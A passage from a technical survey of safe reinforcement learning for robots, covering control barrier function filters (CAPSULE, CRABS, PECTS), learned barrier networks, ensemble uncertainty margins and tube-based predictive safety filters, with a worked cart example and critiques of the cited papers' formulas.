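The form of the penalty matters too. Cheng and colleagues multiply ε by a very large constant, such as 10¹². Narava and colleagues penalize kε² in CAPSULE. With this penalty, ε can be slightly above zero even when a valid action exists, because the square of a tiny violation is almost zero. This differs from their statement that ε is zero in that case. With k = 1,000, the cart's filter would allow an acceleration of about 0.51 instead of 0.47, with a slack of about 0.0045. A much larger k makes the difference negligible.

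Some remedies for infeasibility weaken the check when the model is least reliable. If the solver finds no action, *DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) retrains the model on the same data. If that fails, it scales down the estimated uncertainty until the solver finds one.

### The forerunner with Gaussian processes

Cheng and colleagues built one of the first systems to combine this kind of filter with reinforcement learning. They start from an engineer's rough control-affine model and use a Gaussian process to learn the difference between this model and the real machine. They train the Gaussian process on only the latest 1,000 or so measurements to keep the computation manageable.

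Their barriers are linear, so the filter is a quadratic program. It lowers the predicted h by a multiple of the Gaussian process's standard deviation, usually two for 95% confidence. Each state variable contributes its standard deviation multiplied by the absolute value of its weight in h. The absolute value ensures that uncertainty always lowers the predicted h, whether larger or smaller values of that variable are dangerous.

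Another neural network, the compensator, learns to predict the corrections that the filter has made so far. The system adds the compensator's output to the controller's proposed action, and the filter then checks the sum. Over time, the filter should have less to correct. A poor compensator may produce a bad proposal, but the filter still checks it.

In the first experiment, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The engineer's model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. The filtered controllers stayed within the limit throughout training, while the same learning algorithms without a filter violated it severely. In the second experiment, the controller drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep a distance of at least 2 m. The filtered controllers again had no violations, whereas almost all the unfiltered trials had collisions, even late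 in training. One of the two filtered algorithms never learned to drive well, but it still kept the required distance.

The pendulum result is better than the theory suggests. The learned correction depends only on the state, but an error in mass and length also changes the effect of the torque. The real pendulum responds to torque about 2.7 times as strongly as the engineer's model predicts, and the correction can't represent this exactly, just as it couldn't represent the cart's worn brakes. The proof also extends the 95% confidence from a single prediction to a whole run, which requires the prediction to be within its bounds at every state the system visits.

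### CAPSULE

CAPSULE keeps the structure of this system but replaces the Gaussian process and the engineer's model with an ensemble. Narava and colleagues train the ensemble before the controller acts because earlier work found that learning a control-affine model during reinforcement learning could be unstable.

Each network predicts the change in the state as f(state) + g(state) × action, and CAPSULE averages f and g over the ensemble. The predicted standard deviation depends only on the state, because Narava and colleagues found that including the action made it harder to learn. The margin is therefore the same for every action, so with a linear barrier the problem is still a quadratic program. But the margin can't grow for actions with less predictable effects, such as braking hard on a dusty floor.

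At each step, the reinforcement learning controller proposes an action and the compensator adds its own term. The filter then finds the smallest further correction that satisfies the barrier condition, with slack if necessary. The machine executes the sum of all three. The data from these steps train the controller and the compensator, while the ensemble stays fixed.

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* benchmark, where a robot earns more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. In the benchmark's current version, the limits are 0.74 for the hopper, 2.34 for the walker and 3.21 for HalfCheetah. Each is half the top speed that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm reached after a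 million steps.

The comparison covered three algorithms that limit expected cost, each with a budget of zero. Every method trained for a million steps with each of five random seeds and ran 10 evaluation episodes after each update. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on the hopper, the walker and HalfCheetah, with competitive rewards. One competitor, TRPO-Lag, earned more on the hopper and the walker but broke the speed limit much more often. Violations rose across the algorithms on HalfCheetah, where episodes continue after a fall or a violation. Narava and colleagues show the violation counts as curves and give no totals in the text.

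These results are better evidence for the whole system than for the filter. CAPSULE had a million extra transitions to learn from, and the comparison leaves out any violations that occurred while collecting them. The curves also come from evaluation episodes, so they don't count violations during training, when a filter should help most. None of the competing methods checked individual actions.

### Testing CAPSULE's margin

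CAPSULE's margin leaves out the networks' disagreement because including it would make the filter's optimization problem harder. If two networks have learned different values of g, the gap between their predictions depends on the action, so a margin that included this gap would too. Even with a linear barrier, the filter would then have to solve a second-order cone program, which is harder than a quadratic program but still manageable. Ataei and Dhiman solve a problem of this type in DADEE.

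Their experiment gives some idea of the omission's effect. A simulated wheeled robot had to drive around a couch without hitting it or the walls, while learning its own dynamics. They counted failures as a share of the steps at which a barrier condition was active. When they ignored uncertainty, the failure rate was 24.2%. When they required a 90% probability of satisfying the condition, the rate was 0.9% with a learned estimate of the noise, 0.4% with ensemble disagreement and 0.3% with both.

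The margin may not explain all of this difference. At a required probability of 50%, the margin formula gives zero, so the uncertainty estimates should have no effect. Yet the failure rate was 21.7% with the noise estimate and 5.8% with the ensemble. The ensemble may have predicted the motion more accurately because it averages several networks. The robot also began with almost no data, so its networks probably disagreed more than CAPSULE's do.

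The way CAPSULE applies its margin is a more serious problem. The printed formula subtracts the margin from every state variable and then calculates h. This gives a cautious result only if smaller values of every variable are more dangerous. For the cart, a shorter distance to the wall is more dangerous, but a lower speed is safer.

Suppose the model predicts that the cart will be at d = 1.3 with v = 2 after coasting for one step, and that the margins are 0.02 m and 0.2 m/s. Without a margin, h is 0.30. CAPSULE's formula would check d = 1.28 and v = 1.8, which gives h = 0.47, so the margin makes the state look safer. The worst combination is d = 1.28 and v = 2.2, where h is 0.07.

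From the starting state at d = 1.5 and v = 2, with κ = 0.5, this changes which accelerations the filter allows:

| Margin | Distance and speed checked for coasting | Next h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 m, 2.0 m/s | 0.30 | 0.47 m/s² |
| CAPSULE's formula | 1.28 m, 1.8 m/s | 0.47 | 2.19 m/s² |
| Worst combination | 1.28 m, 2.2 m/s | 0.07 | −1.62 m/s² |

With the same margins, the correct check requires fairly hard braking, while CAPSULE's formula allows the cart to accelerate at over 2 m/s².

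The same problem arises with the benchmark's speed limits. Narava and colleagues don't specify the barrier function they used, but the natural choice for h is the speed limit minus the speed. When a robot is running forwards, subtracting a margin from its speed raises h. Suppose the hopper is moving at 0.70, the limit is 0.74, and the model predicts a speed of 0.80 at the next step. With a margin of 0.1, the formula uses a speed of 0.70 and passes an action that the model predicts will break the limit.

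The code may handle the signs correctly even though the formula doesn't. If the code follows the formula, CAPSULE's low violation counts must come from its other parts, such as accurate average predictions. Either way, the experiments don't show that this margin makes the robots safer.

The problem is easy to fix. For linear barriers, the method that Cheng and colleagues used in 2019 gives the right sign for each variable. Emam and colleagues handle curved barriers by checking every combination of high and low errors and using the worst. The cart's two variables have four combinations, but a drone with 12 variables has 4,096. Their continuous-time condition is linear in the error, so the worst case is always one of these combinations. With discrete steps and a curved h, the worst case may lie between them.

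### Constraints that react too late

The cart's barrier works one step ahead because it includes the speed, which the brakes change immediately. An engineer might instead choose h = d, since the constraint is only that the cart must not reach the wall. From d = 1.5 and v = 2, the next distance is 1.3 − 0.005u, which ranges only from 1.31 m under full braking to 1.29 m at an acceleration of 2 m/s². The filter passes all actions in this range with κ = 0.5 and rejects them all with κ = 0.9.

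Many simulators calculate the next position from the old speed and only then update the speed, so the action has no effect on the next position. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu and Belta, 2025) defines the relative degree of h as the number of steps before an action can change it. In such a simulator, the distance has relative degree two. Whether the barrier condition holds then depends entirely on how the system moves by itself, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes for continuous time. The pendulum experiment by Cheng and colleagues avoided this because its simulator calculated the angle from the new speed, so torque affected the angle within the same step.

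Higher-order barriers deal with the delay by turning the original condition into a new barrier. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) developed them in continuous time, with the distance between two vehicles as an example. For discrete steps and relative degree two, the new barrier is

ψ = h(next state) − κ₁·h(current state).

The action first affects ψ at the next step, so the filter requires the next ψ to be at least κ₂ times the current ψ. If h and ψ both start non-negative and the filter always finds a suitable action, both stay non-negative.

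For the cart with h = d and κ₁ = 0.9, ψ is 0.1d − 0.1v, which is non-negative as long as the speed in metres per second does not exceed the distance in metres. The higher-order barrier turns a limit on position into a speed limit that falls as the cart approaches the wall, and the condition is linear in the action.

However, the construction does not account for the strength of the brakes. With κ₁ = 0.8, the cart may travel at 2 m/s when it is only 1 m from the wall, but the filter would then require braking at 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. With κ₁ = 0.9, full braking is just enough at speeds up to 2 m/s. But the cart must then be at least 2 m from the wall to travel at 2 m/s, even though it can stop in 1 m. This rules out the starting state in the earlier example, 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s.

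Liu and Belta point out that disturbances accumulate over the steps before the action takes effect, so a margin for one step may be too small. Their method evaluates the average of the worst outcomes over these steps and adds variables that relax the condition when the solver would otherwise find no action. Constraints such as a position limit and a speed limit may also have different relative degrees, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that the designer then has to treat each one separately.

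Higher-order barriers don't work for some systems. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the action loses its influence at certain states, so no function can both meet the definition and keep the output within its limits. Walking and hopping robots may come close to this, since a hopper in mid-air can do little to change its forward speed.

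Even where a suitable barrier exists, someone has to find it, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the engineer has already done so.

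## Learning the barrier function from data

For the cart, elementary mechanics gives a barrier function in one line. Few machines are so simple, and *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) calls constructing the barrier the bottleneck of the approach. Luo and Ma's CRABS and Kaypak and colleagues' PECTS instead train a neural network to act as the barrier, alongside the ensemble that predicts the machine's motion.

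### Why a formula is hard to write

A function that is negative in every unsafe state is easy to write. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) calls such a function a candidate. It is a valid barrier only if, in every state where it is non-negative, the machine has some action that satisfies the barrier condition. This requirement is difficult to meet because motors and brakes have limited strength.

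Their example is an object with limited acceleration that must not cross a line. Like the cart's higher-order barrier, the candidate limits the object's speed to a fixed multiple of its distance, which can require more braking than is available. With a smaller multiple, the same problem occurs at higher speeds, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. So and colleagues conclude that the only valid multiple is zero, which forbids all motion towards the line.

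Many engineers settle for a candidate barrier function. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) notes that hand-designed barriers often need a lot of tuning and may guarantee nothing when the machine's inputs are limited. In *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, Yin, So and colleagues (2025) note that many planners with discrete-time barriers use functions that meet only the first condition.

A computer can find the viable states with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, usually on a grid that covers all possible states. With 50 grid points per variable, the cart needs 2,500 points, but a drone with 12 state variables needs about 2 × 10²⁰. The practical limit is about five variables, according to So and colleagues.

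A neural network doesn't need a grid. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveys networks used as barriers and as two related kinds of certificate. The simplest approach is to sample many states and penalize the network wherever it breaks one of the two conditions. However, So and colleagues point out that a network can avoid every penalty and still certify very few states, or none. For example, if h is negative everywhere, it certifies no states but breaks neither condition, since the barrier condition applies only where h is non-negative.

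The usual remedy is to label some states as safe and require h to be non-negative there, but choosing these states is difficult. If they include irrecoverable states, such as the cart at 0.8 m and 2 m/s, no valid barrier can satisfy all the labels. If too few states are labeled, the barrier may be valid but far too conservative. Ideally, the labels would mark exactly the viable states, but knowing those states would already provide a barrier.

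### Two requirements built into the formula

CRABS needs only one state labelled as safe, the starting state. It learns a barrier for one particular policy, at first the safe one it begins with. Luo and Ma set three requirements:

1. At the starting state, h is non-negative.
2. In every unsafe state, h is negative.
3. Wherever h is non-negative, it is also non-negative at every next state that the model predicts under the policy's action.

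The third requirement is the barrier condition with κ = 0, applied to the worst predicted state. If all three requirements hold and the real next state is never worse than the worst prediction, the system stays safe by the same induction as for the cart. Every certified state also has a feasible action, because the policy's own action satisfies the condition there.

CRABS builds the first two requirements into the formula for h:

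h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s).

Here s₀ is the starting state, f is an ordinary neural network, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. An engineer writes B from the stated constraints alone, so that B is close to 0 in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones.

Whatever the weights of the network f, h is positive at the starting state and negative in every unsafe state. At the starting state, the softplus term is log 2, or about 0.69, so h is about 0.31. In an unsafe state, B alone makes h negative. Where B is zero, h is non-negative as long as f(s) exceeds f(s₀) by no more than about 0.54, so training f determines which safe states to certify. For the cart, B would mark only the wall as unsafe, and f would have to learn that 0.8 m from the wall is too close at 2 m/s.

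The B that Luo and Ma used has a small flaw. For a pole that must stay within a certain angle, B is 100 × (angle/limit − 1) beyond the limit and zero below it. This formula gives 0 at the limit, not 1 as they state, and reaches 1 only when the angle exceeds the limit by 1%. With their limit of 1.5 radians, h could therefore be positive up to 1.515 radians. Using a limit of 1.485 in the formula would fix this.

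### Searching for states that break the third requirement

The third requirement has to hold at every certified state. There are infinitely many of these, so CRABS searches for the worst ones. It defines the violation at a state as the largest value of −h over the predicted next states. If the violation is positive, the policy may leave the certified region from that state. CRABS uses adversarial training, which alternates between finding certified states with large violations and adjusting the network f to reduce them.

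The search maintains 10,000 candidate states and updates them with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. In each round, the algorithm moves every candidate a short way in the direction that increases the violation and adds random noise. It then accepts or rejects each move by a rule that favours large violations without forcing all the candidates to the same place. Luo and Ma preferred this to following the gradient alone, because many runs of gradient ascent are likely to end at the same state. The network changes little between updates, so each search can start from the previous candidates.

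When the search finds a violation, the update raises h at the bad next state. If the violating state is on the edge of the certified region, the update also lowers h at that state, which removes it from the region.

This process can identify irrecoverable states without labels for them. Suppose the network wrongly certifies the cart at 0.8 m and 2 m/s. Whatever the policy does from there, the cart eventually hits the wall, where h is negative. At some step along the way, h must therefore change from non-negative to negative, which violates the third requirement. Each correction may move the violation to an earlier step, until the original state is no longer certified.

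The search may still miss a violation, and Luo and Ma say they don't aim for a formal guarantee. The model is another weak point because CRABS evaluates h only at the mean predictions of its five ensemble members.

### Exploring within the certified region

To collect data, CRABS draws 100 actions from a noisy version of the current policy and looks for one whose predicted next states are all certified. If it finds none, it uses the action of the policy itself, which Luo and Ma call the safeguard policy in this role. Unlike the one-step filter, CRABS doesn't minimize the change to a proposed action.

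The printed test for these actions is less strict than the third requirement. It accepts a violation of up to 1, so h may be as low as −1 at a predicted next state. The requirement implies a threshold of 0, which Luo and Ma use when they train the policy. The threshold of 1 appears in both their conference paper and its 2022 revision. If the code used it, exploration could take the system out of the certified region, and the induction would fail. The test could even pass an action that the model predicts will tilt the pole almost 2% beyond its limit. The 1 may be left over from an earlier definition of the certified region, since another formula in the paper defines it as the states where h is at most 1.

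If the certified region is too small, the policy can't explore enough to improve. CRABS therefore adds a penalty to the barrier's training loss, equal to 0.001 times the average of

max(0, previous h − new h)

over the candidate states. This penalizes the network for lowering h anywhere, so the region tends to grow from one round to the next. Better predictions also help, because the third requirement is easier to meet when the ensemble members agree. The disadvantage is that the penalty also resists corrections. If the previous region contained an irrecoverable state, removing it costs something, though the small weight of 0.001 limits the effect.

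### Four tasks with a pendulum and a cart

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks. *Upright* and *Tilt* use a motorized pendulum, which has two state variables. *Move* and *Swing* use a cart with a pole hinged on top, which has four.

| Task | Constraints | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pole within 1.5 radians of vertical | Keeping the pole upright |
| Tilt | Pole within 1.5 radians of vertical | Holding the pole at about 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which the motor can balance it |
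| Move | Pole within 0.2 radians of vertical, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart far from the centre |
| Swing | Pole within 1.5 radians of vertical, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Swinging the pole to large angles |

In all but *Upright*, the reward encourages the controller to take risks. In *Tilt*, for example, the pole can easily lean too far for the motor to hold it.

CRABS had no violations during training in any of its four runs on each task. All four competing methods had many violations, with several hundred on some tasks. One of them, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm called SAC, earned the highest rewards on *Move* and *Swing*. CRABS earned reasonable rewards on every task and learned faster at first.

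However, the count excludes the training that produced the safe initial policy. Luo and Ma ran SAC for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first safe one. SAC has no protection against violations, so this stage may well have caused some. On a real machine, the initial policy would have to come from another source, such as a simulator or an engineer. For *Move* and *Swing*, they also trained the ensemble on 500 safe trajectories before exploration began. Two of the competing methods, SAC and CPO, also started with a safe policy, and the other two had 40,000 recorded steps, which included unsafe trajectories.

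Luo and Ma also ran CRABS with a handwritten barrier instead of a trained one. This version earned low rewards and had many violations. They suspect that the safeguard policy sometimes couldn't find an action that kept the system in the certified region. If so, the handwritten function was not a valid barrier. A better formula might have worked, but the result shows that a plausible one can easily fail, even with at most four state variables.

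There is little evidence on larger systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a class project by Chen and Flannery, tried CRABS on a double pendulum and a hopping robot, each with 11 observed variables. Training undid the safe initial policy and the robots behaved unsafely, but Chen and Flannery had time for only a few runs and consider the result inconclusive. Their ensemble's uncertainty became low for the states the hopper visited, so they suspect the dynamics model was not the problem. Luo and Ma, by contrast, expected the model to be the main difficulty in larger systems.

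### Labels from a laser scanner

CRABS requires a formula for the constraints, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has no formula for the positions of the walls. PECTS learns the barrier from sensor data instead. The name stands for Probabilistic Ensembles with CBF-constrained Trajectory Sampling, where CBF means control barrier function. PECTS plans the actions itself rather than filtering those of a separate controller. It chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the learned barrier condition.

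In the experiments by Kaypak and colleagues, a simulated robot has a laser scanner with 36 beams and a range of 5 m. A program samples states near the robot and labels each one unsafe if the robot's body would overlap any of the points where the beams hit an obstacle, and safe otherwise. The robot can therefore learn where the walls are without hitting them.

This labelling is enough for two of the three robots in the experiments, a unicycle model and a car with steering. The controller sets their speed directly, so they can stop within one time step of 0.02 seconds and have essentially no irrecoverable states.

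The third robot, a double integrator, is more like the cart. It controls its acceleration, up to 3 m/s² in each direction, so it can be clear of a wall and still unable to stop in time. The program enlarges this robot's body by an amount proportional to the square of its speed towards each laser point. Braking at 3 m/s² from speed v takes a distance of v²/6, or about 0.38 m at the top speed of 1.5 m/s, so with the right constant the enlarged body covers the stopping distance. But an engineer has then already worked out much of what the barrier should learn. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that PECTS depends on complicated sensor programs for such robots.

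So and colleagues instead get their labels by running a policy from many states and recording the worst safety margin along each path. They then train a network to predict this value. This extends the evasive-manoeuvre barrier that Ames and colleagues described by allowing any policy in place of the manoeuvre. So and colleagues prove that the exact value is always a valid barrier, but the network only approximates it.

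Yin and colleagues adapted the idea to discrete time steps and tested it on a simulated racing car that planned 15 steps ahead. With the learned barrier and an improved way of sampling plans, the car crashed in 4% of trials, compared with 46% for a similar planner with a simpler handmade barrier. The better sampling explains part of this difference. On a track with obstacles, adding the better sampling to the planner with the handmade barrier greatly reduced crashes, but the version with the learned barrier still did better, so a barrier can be useful even if it hasn't been verified.

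### Training the barrier in PECTS

PECTS trains its barrier with three losses. In each case, the network pays a penalty only if a value is on the wrong side of a small positive margin ε, which may differ between the losses:

safe states: average of max(0, ε − h(s))

unsafe states: average of max(0, h(s) + ε)

recorded actions: average of max(0, ε − Γ(s, a)).

The first two make h positive in states labelled safe and negative in those labelled unsafe. Kaypak and colleagues give unsafe states twice the weight and a larger margin, because certifying an unsafe state is worse than rejecting a safe one.

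The third loss concerns the barrier condition. Γ is the margin by which an action satisfies this condition according to one ensemble member, and the loss averages over all members and recorded state-action pairs. If Γ is non-negative for a recorded action, at least one suitable action exists in that state. But the loss covers only states the robot has visited, and PECTS has no equivalent of the search in CRABS, so violations elsewhere can go unnoticed until a plan reaches them.

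### A margin for noise

Like SHIELD, PECTS applies the barrier condition to the expected value of the next h, here with κ = 0.95. Calculating the expected value of a neural network's output exactly is usually impossible, and estimating it from samples would take too long at every step of every plan. PECTS uses a lower bound instead:

Γ = h(m) − κ·h(s) − L·√(trace of the covariance).

Here m is the mean next state that one ensemble member predicts, and L is the barrier's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast h can change with the state. The trace is the sum of the predicted variances of the state variables.

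If the real next state is at distance r from m, then h at that state is at least h(m) − L·r. Averaged over the noise, h at the next state is therefore at least h(m) minus L times the average distance. The average distance is at most the root mean square distance, which is the square root of the trace. So if Γ is non-negative, the barrier condition holds for that member's prediction.

The bound requires a network with a known L. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. PECTS therefore uses a network design from *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023). No layer in this design can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. Wang and Manchester compute the weights from free parameters so that this holds for all parameter values, which makes ordinary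 gradient training possible. A scaling factor sets L to any chosen value. Kaypak and colleagues chose L = 1 and added a final function that keeps h between −1 and 1.

The margin can be much larger than necessary. In the cart example, at 1.5 m and 2 m/s, h = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, so the check requires h to be at least 0.25 after the next step. Coasting for one step gives a predicted distance of 1.3 m and a predicted speed of 2 m/s, with standard deviations of, say, 0.01 m and 0.1 m/s. The barrier d − v²/4 has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.6 for speeds up to 2.5 m/s, so the margin is about 0.16. This reduces the predicted h from 0.30 to 0.14, and the check blocks coasting. But the true expected h is 0.2975 because the good and bad outcomes nearly cancel, so the margin is about 64 times the average loss of 0.0025.

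The extra margin isn't entirely wasted, because it protects against some of the worst outcomes, which a condition on the average barely constrains. Kaypak and colleagues also derive bounds on the exit probability from the condition, and show how much extra margin would make up for errors in the model. Unlike the printed formula in CAPSULE, this margin always lowers the predicted h. But it includes noise in every state variable, even one that hardly affects safety.

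The noise in the experiments is so small that the looseness matters little. If an ensemble member predicts the unicycle's noise correctly, the margin is about 0.0013. Standing still then satisfies the condition if h is at least 0.026. Closer to the boundary, the robot has to move to a state with a higher h.

### Planning with sampled actions

At each time step, PECTS samples a batch of action sequences that vary randomly around its previous plan. The sequences are 25 steps (0.5 seconds) long for the unicycle and the double integrator, and 40 steps (0.8 seconds) long for the car.

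PECTS tests each sequence on several particles, which are simulated copies of the robot. At every step, it picks a random ensemble member for each particle and draws the particle's next state from that member's Gaussian prediction. After many steps, the particles can follow any distribution, even one with separate groups, rather than only a single Gaussian.

If Γ is negative for any particle at any step, the sequence is unsafe. PECTS then replaces the actions up to and including that step with the corresponding actions from a randomly chosen safe sequence in the batch. It updates the particles and the predicted reward to match, then continues with the rest of the original sequence. If this leads to another violation, it makes another replacement.

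Kaypak and colleagues compare this to the sampling method by Yin and colleagues, which also moves unsafe samples onto safe paths. In a simulation of the racing car, that method needed 40 sampled trajectories to match the collision rate that took 190 without it.

After this first batch, PECTS averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. It samples and checks a second batch around the average, then executes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't execute the average itself because averaging two safe plans can give an unsafe one. For example, if one plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may hit the pillar.

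Changing the ensemble member at every step can understate effects that build up over a plan. Suppose one of five members correctly predicts that the brakes are weak. With enough particles, at least one will probably use that member at each step, so the check will include its prediction. But each particle uses it for only about one step in five, so hardly any particle shows the full effect of weak brakes.

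If every sequence in the batch is unsafe at the same step, PECTS resets its plan to zero and starts again. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode, which ignores the reward and no longer requires Γ to be non-negative. In this mode, it searches for actions that maximize Γ along the plan, dividing each value by its step number so that the earliest steps count most. This is a sensible response to infeasibility, but it does not guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision.

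### Results in six settings

Kaypak and colleagues tested the three robots on two tasks each. In the circle task, the robot gets the most reward for driving fast around a circle with a radius of 1.5 m, but obstacles at 1.25 m on either side block part of it. In the other task, the robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The team trained five policies per setting from different random seeds and tested each on 200 episodes.

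The closest competitor was the ensemble planner that Chua and colleagues published in 2018, combined with a neural network that classifies states as safe or unsafe. It learns from the same kind of sensor labels as PECTS, and its planner subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each state classified as unsafe. The results are average rewards for the circle task and success rates for the goal task:

| Setting | PECTS: result | PECTS: safe episodes | Planner with classifier: result | Planner with classifier: safe episodes |
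|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 1,195 | 100% | 1,275 | 100% |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Car, circle | 1,154 | 100% | 1,239 | 89.5% |
| Car, goal | 98.0% | 100% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Double integrator, circle | 1,107 | 100% | 1,149 | 100% |
| Double integrator, goal | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

PECTS had no violations in any setting. The planner with a classifier also had none in five of them, and it earned more reward on all three circle tasks. PECTS probably earned less because its barrier keeps the robot further from the obstacles, while the best path runs close to them. For the unicycle's goal task, Kaypak and colleagues show that the learned barrier marked every unsafe state correctly but also excluded a narrow strip of safe states around each obstacle.

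The classifier failed only on the car's circle task. The car can stop almost at once, so a lack of braking distance can't explain the failure. Errors in the classifier or the dynamics model seem more likely, or the planner may not have found a safe sequence in time. The comparison therefore favours PECTS as a whole but gives little evidence about whether its barrier recognizes irrecoverable states. The double integrator would be the best test of that, but the classifier, with the same speed-dependent labels, was as safe as PECTS there.

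The other three competing methods limit expected cost. Their share of safe episodes ranged from 76.6% to 100%, although they trained for 5,000 episodes and PECTS for only 500. PPO-Lag, one of the three, was fully safe on the double integrator's circle task and earned a reward of 1,270, compared with 1,107 for PECTS.

All these figures describe trained policies, so they can't be compared directly with the zero violations of CRABS, which Luo and Ma counted during training. Kaypak and colleagues don't report how often the robots hit obstacles during training, when both the barrier and the ensemble were still inaccurate. They do report that early in training the planner sometimes found no acceptable actions and had to use its recovery mode. This became rarer over time and never happened in the final tests.

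### Verification and new obstacles

Bhave and Khound note that penalizing violations at sampled states doesn't make a network a certificate. Some researchers therefore try to prove after training that the barrier meets its conditions everywhere. One method, for ReLU networks, uses the network's piecewise linear output. Others calculate bounds on the output over regions of states. Yin and colleagues warn that this verification can be intractable or inconclusive, especially with discrete time steps, where the barrier condition may not be linear in the action.

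Even a successful proof applies only to one barrier in one fixed environment. If someone moves an obstacle, engineers have to train and verify the barrier again. The barrier in PECTS has the same limitation because its input includes the robot's position on the map.

Bhave and Khound instead describe the robot's state relative to a single obstacle, so that a controller can apply the same barrier to each obstacle on a new map. This works only if the relative description contains enough information to predict how it will change. For example, an aircraft whose rotors push it upwards can brake hard when descending towards an obstacle by increasing thrust, but when rising towards one it can only reduce thrust and let gravity slow it. A barrier that receives the distance and closing speed but not the direction of the obstacle can't distinguish these cases, and in their tests such a barrier let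 the aircraft hit obstacles.

In one study of a simulated drone with 12 state variables, researchers found a relative description of the state that contains all the necessary information. The barrier they trained with it worked on new maps without retraining. However, they assumed known dynamics and checked the barrier only at sampled states, so they describe the result as a statistical estimate, not a proof.

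## Predicting the range of states over several steps

A filter without a barrier function can certify an action by planning ahead and checking that the machine can return to a region known to be safe. This requires the range of possible states at every step of the plan. An ensemble predicts only one step ahead from an exactly known state. The starting state for the second step is uncertain, so the filter has to compute where a whole set of states could go.

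Suppose the cart is coasting towards the wall at 2 m/s, and a bumpy floor can change its speed by up to 0.1 m/s during each step of 0.1 seconds. After one step, the speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. The distance after the second step is then uncertain by 1 cm either way, even if the model turns speeds into distances perfectly. After ten steps, the speed could be off by 1 m/s and the distance by 45 cm. Control engineers use the word "tube" for the sequence of sets that should contain the real state at each step.

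### How deviations grow

A system with one state variable shows most of what matters. Suppose that

next state = 1.1 × state + action + noise.

The filter plans as if the noise were zero. Subtracting the plan from the real motion gives

next deviation = 1.1 × deviation + noise.

The growth factor of 1.1 means that deviations grow by themselves, as they do for a pole balanced upright. If the noise at each step is independent and has variance 0.01, the variance of the deviation follows

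next variance = 1.1² × variance + 0.01.

The standard deviation is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and about 0.52 after ten.

An engineer may know only that the noise never exceeds 0.1 in size. The largest possible deviation, or radius, then follows

next radius = 1.1 × radius + 0.1,

which reaches about 1.59 after ten steps. This is three times the standard deviation because the worst case has the noise pushing in the same direction every time, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

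### Planning to correct deviations

Both calculations assume that the machine carries out a fixed list of actions whatever happens. In reality, the controller will measure each new state and correct for it. A plan that ignores these corrections predicts too wide a range, and the filter then blocks actions that would have been harmless. Planning filters therefore often include a simple correction rule in the plan:

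action = planned action + K × (real state − planned state).

With K = −0.3, the growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.8. The standard deviation stays below 0.17 however long the plan is, and the worst-case radius never exceeds 0.5.

Planned actions must leave room for the corrections. If deviations can reach 0.5, the correction rule may add or subtract up to 0.15, so the planned actions have to stay at least 0.15 inside the machine's limits.

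A growth factor below 1 also allows a tube of constant width. Wabersich and colleagues use a single set that contains the deviation with a chosen probability at every time step, and they shrink the constraints by that set. In the example, a 95% set would extend 0.33 to either side of the plan. With a growth factor of 1.1, no set of fixed size would contain the deviation with 95% probability at every time step.

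X-MPSC and UPSi start each new plan at the measured state, which resets the deviation to zero. Wabersich and colleagues note that this works for worst-case bounds but prevents a direct calculation of probabilities, which requires the deviation to evolve without resets from the start of the run. Their filter therefore continues from the planned state and uses the correction rule to handle the difference between the planned and measured states. For X-MPSC and UPSi, a probability attached to the tube describes one plan and doesn't carry over directly to a whole run.

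With several state variables, K is a matrix and must be chosen with some care. Gronauer and colleagues say that K should keep deviations from growing, but they set every entry to 0.5 in all four of their tasks. With the signs printed in their paper, this choice would make some deviations grow, because a drone above its planned height would get more thrust and a pendulum that had swung too far would get extra torque in the same direction.

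If the code uses the same signs, the predicted tubes are wider than with no correction, so the filter is stricter and errs on the side of safety. But when the solver fails and the filter falls back on an earlier plan, X-MPSC also applies the rule to the real machine, which would push the machine away from that plan. The effect may be small, since an action changes the state only a little in one short time step. Gronauer and colleagues expect that tuning K for each task would reduce violations, but they did not test this.

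### Ellipsoids

For a machine with several state variables, the filter needs a compact description of a region in many dimensions. Both ensemble filters use ellipsoids. An ellipsoid has a centre z and a matrix P, and contains every state s for which

(s − z)ᵀ P⁻¹ (s − z) ≤ 1.

With one variable, P is the squared radius. For a drone with 12 variables, the centre takes 12 numbers and the matrix takes 78. These counts stay the same at every step of the plan.

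An ellipsoid is also easy to check against a flat constraint, such as a maximum position or angle. If the constraint is hᵀs ≤ d, the whole ellipsoid satisfies it when

hᵀz + √(hᵀPh) ≤ d.

The square root is the ellipsoid's half-width in the direction of the limit, so the filter just adds a margin to the planned state.

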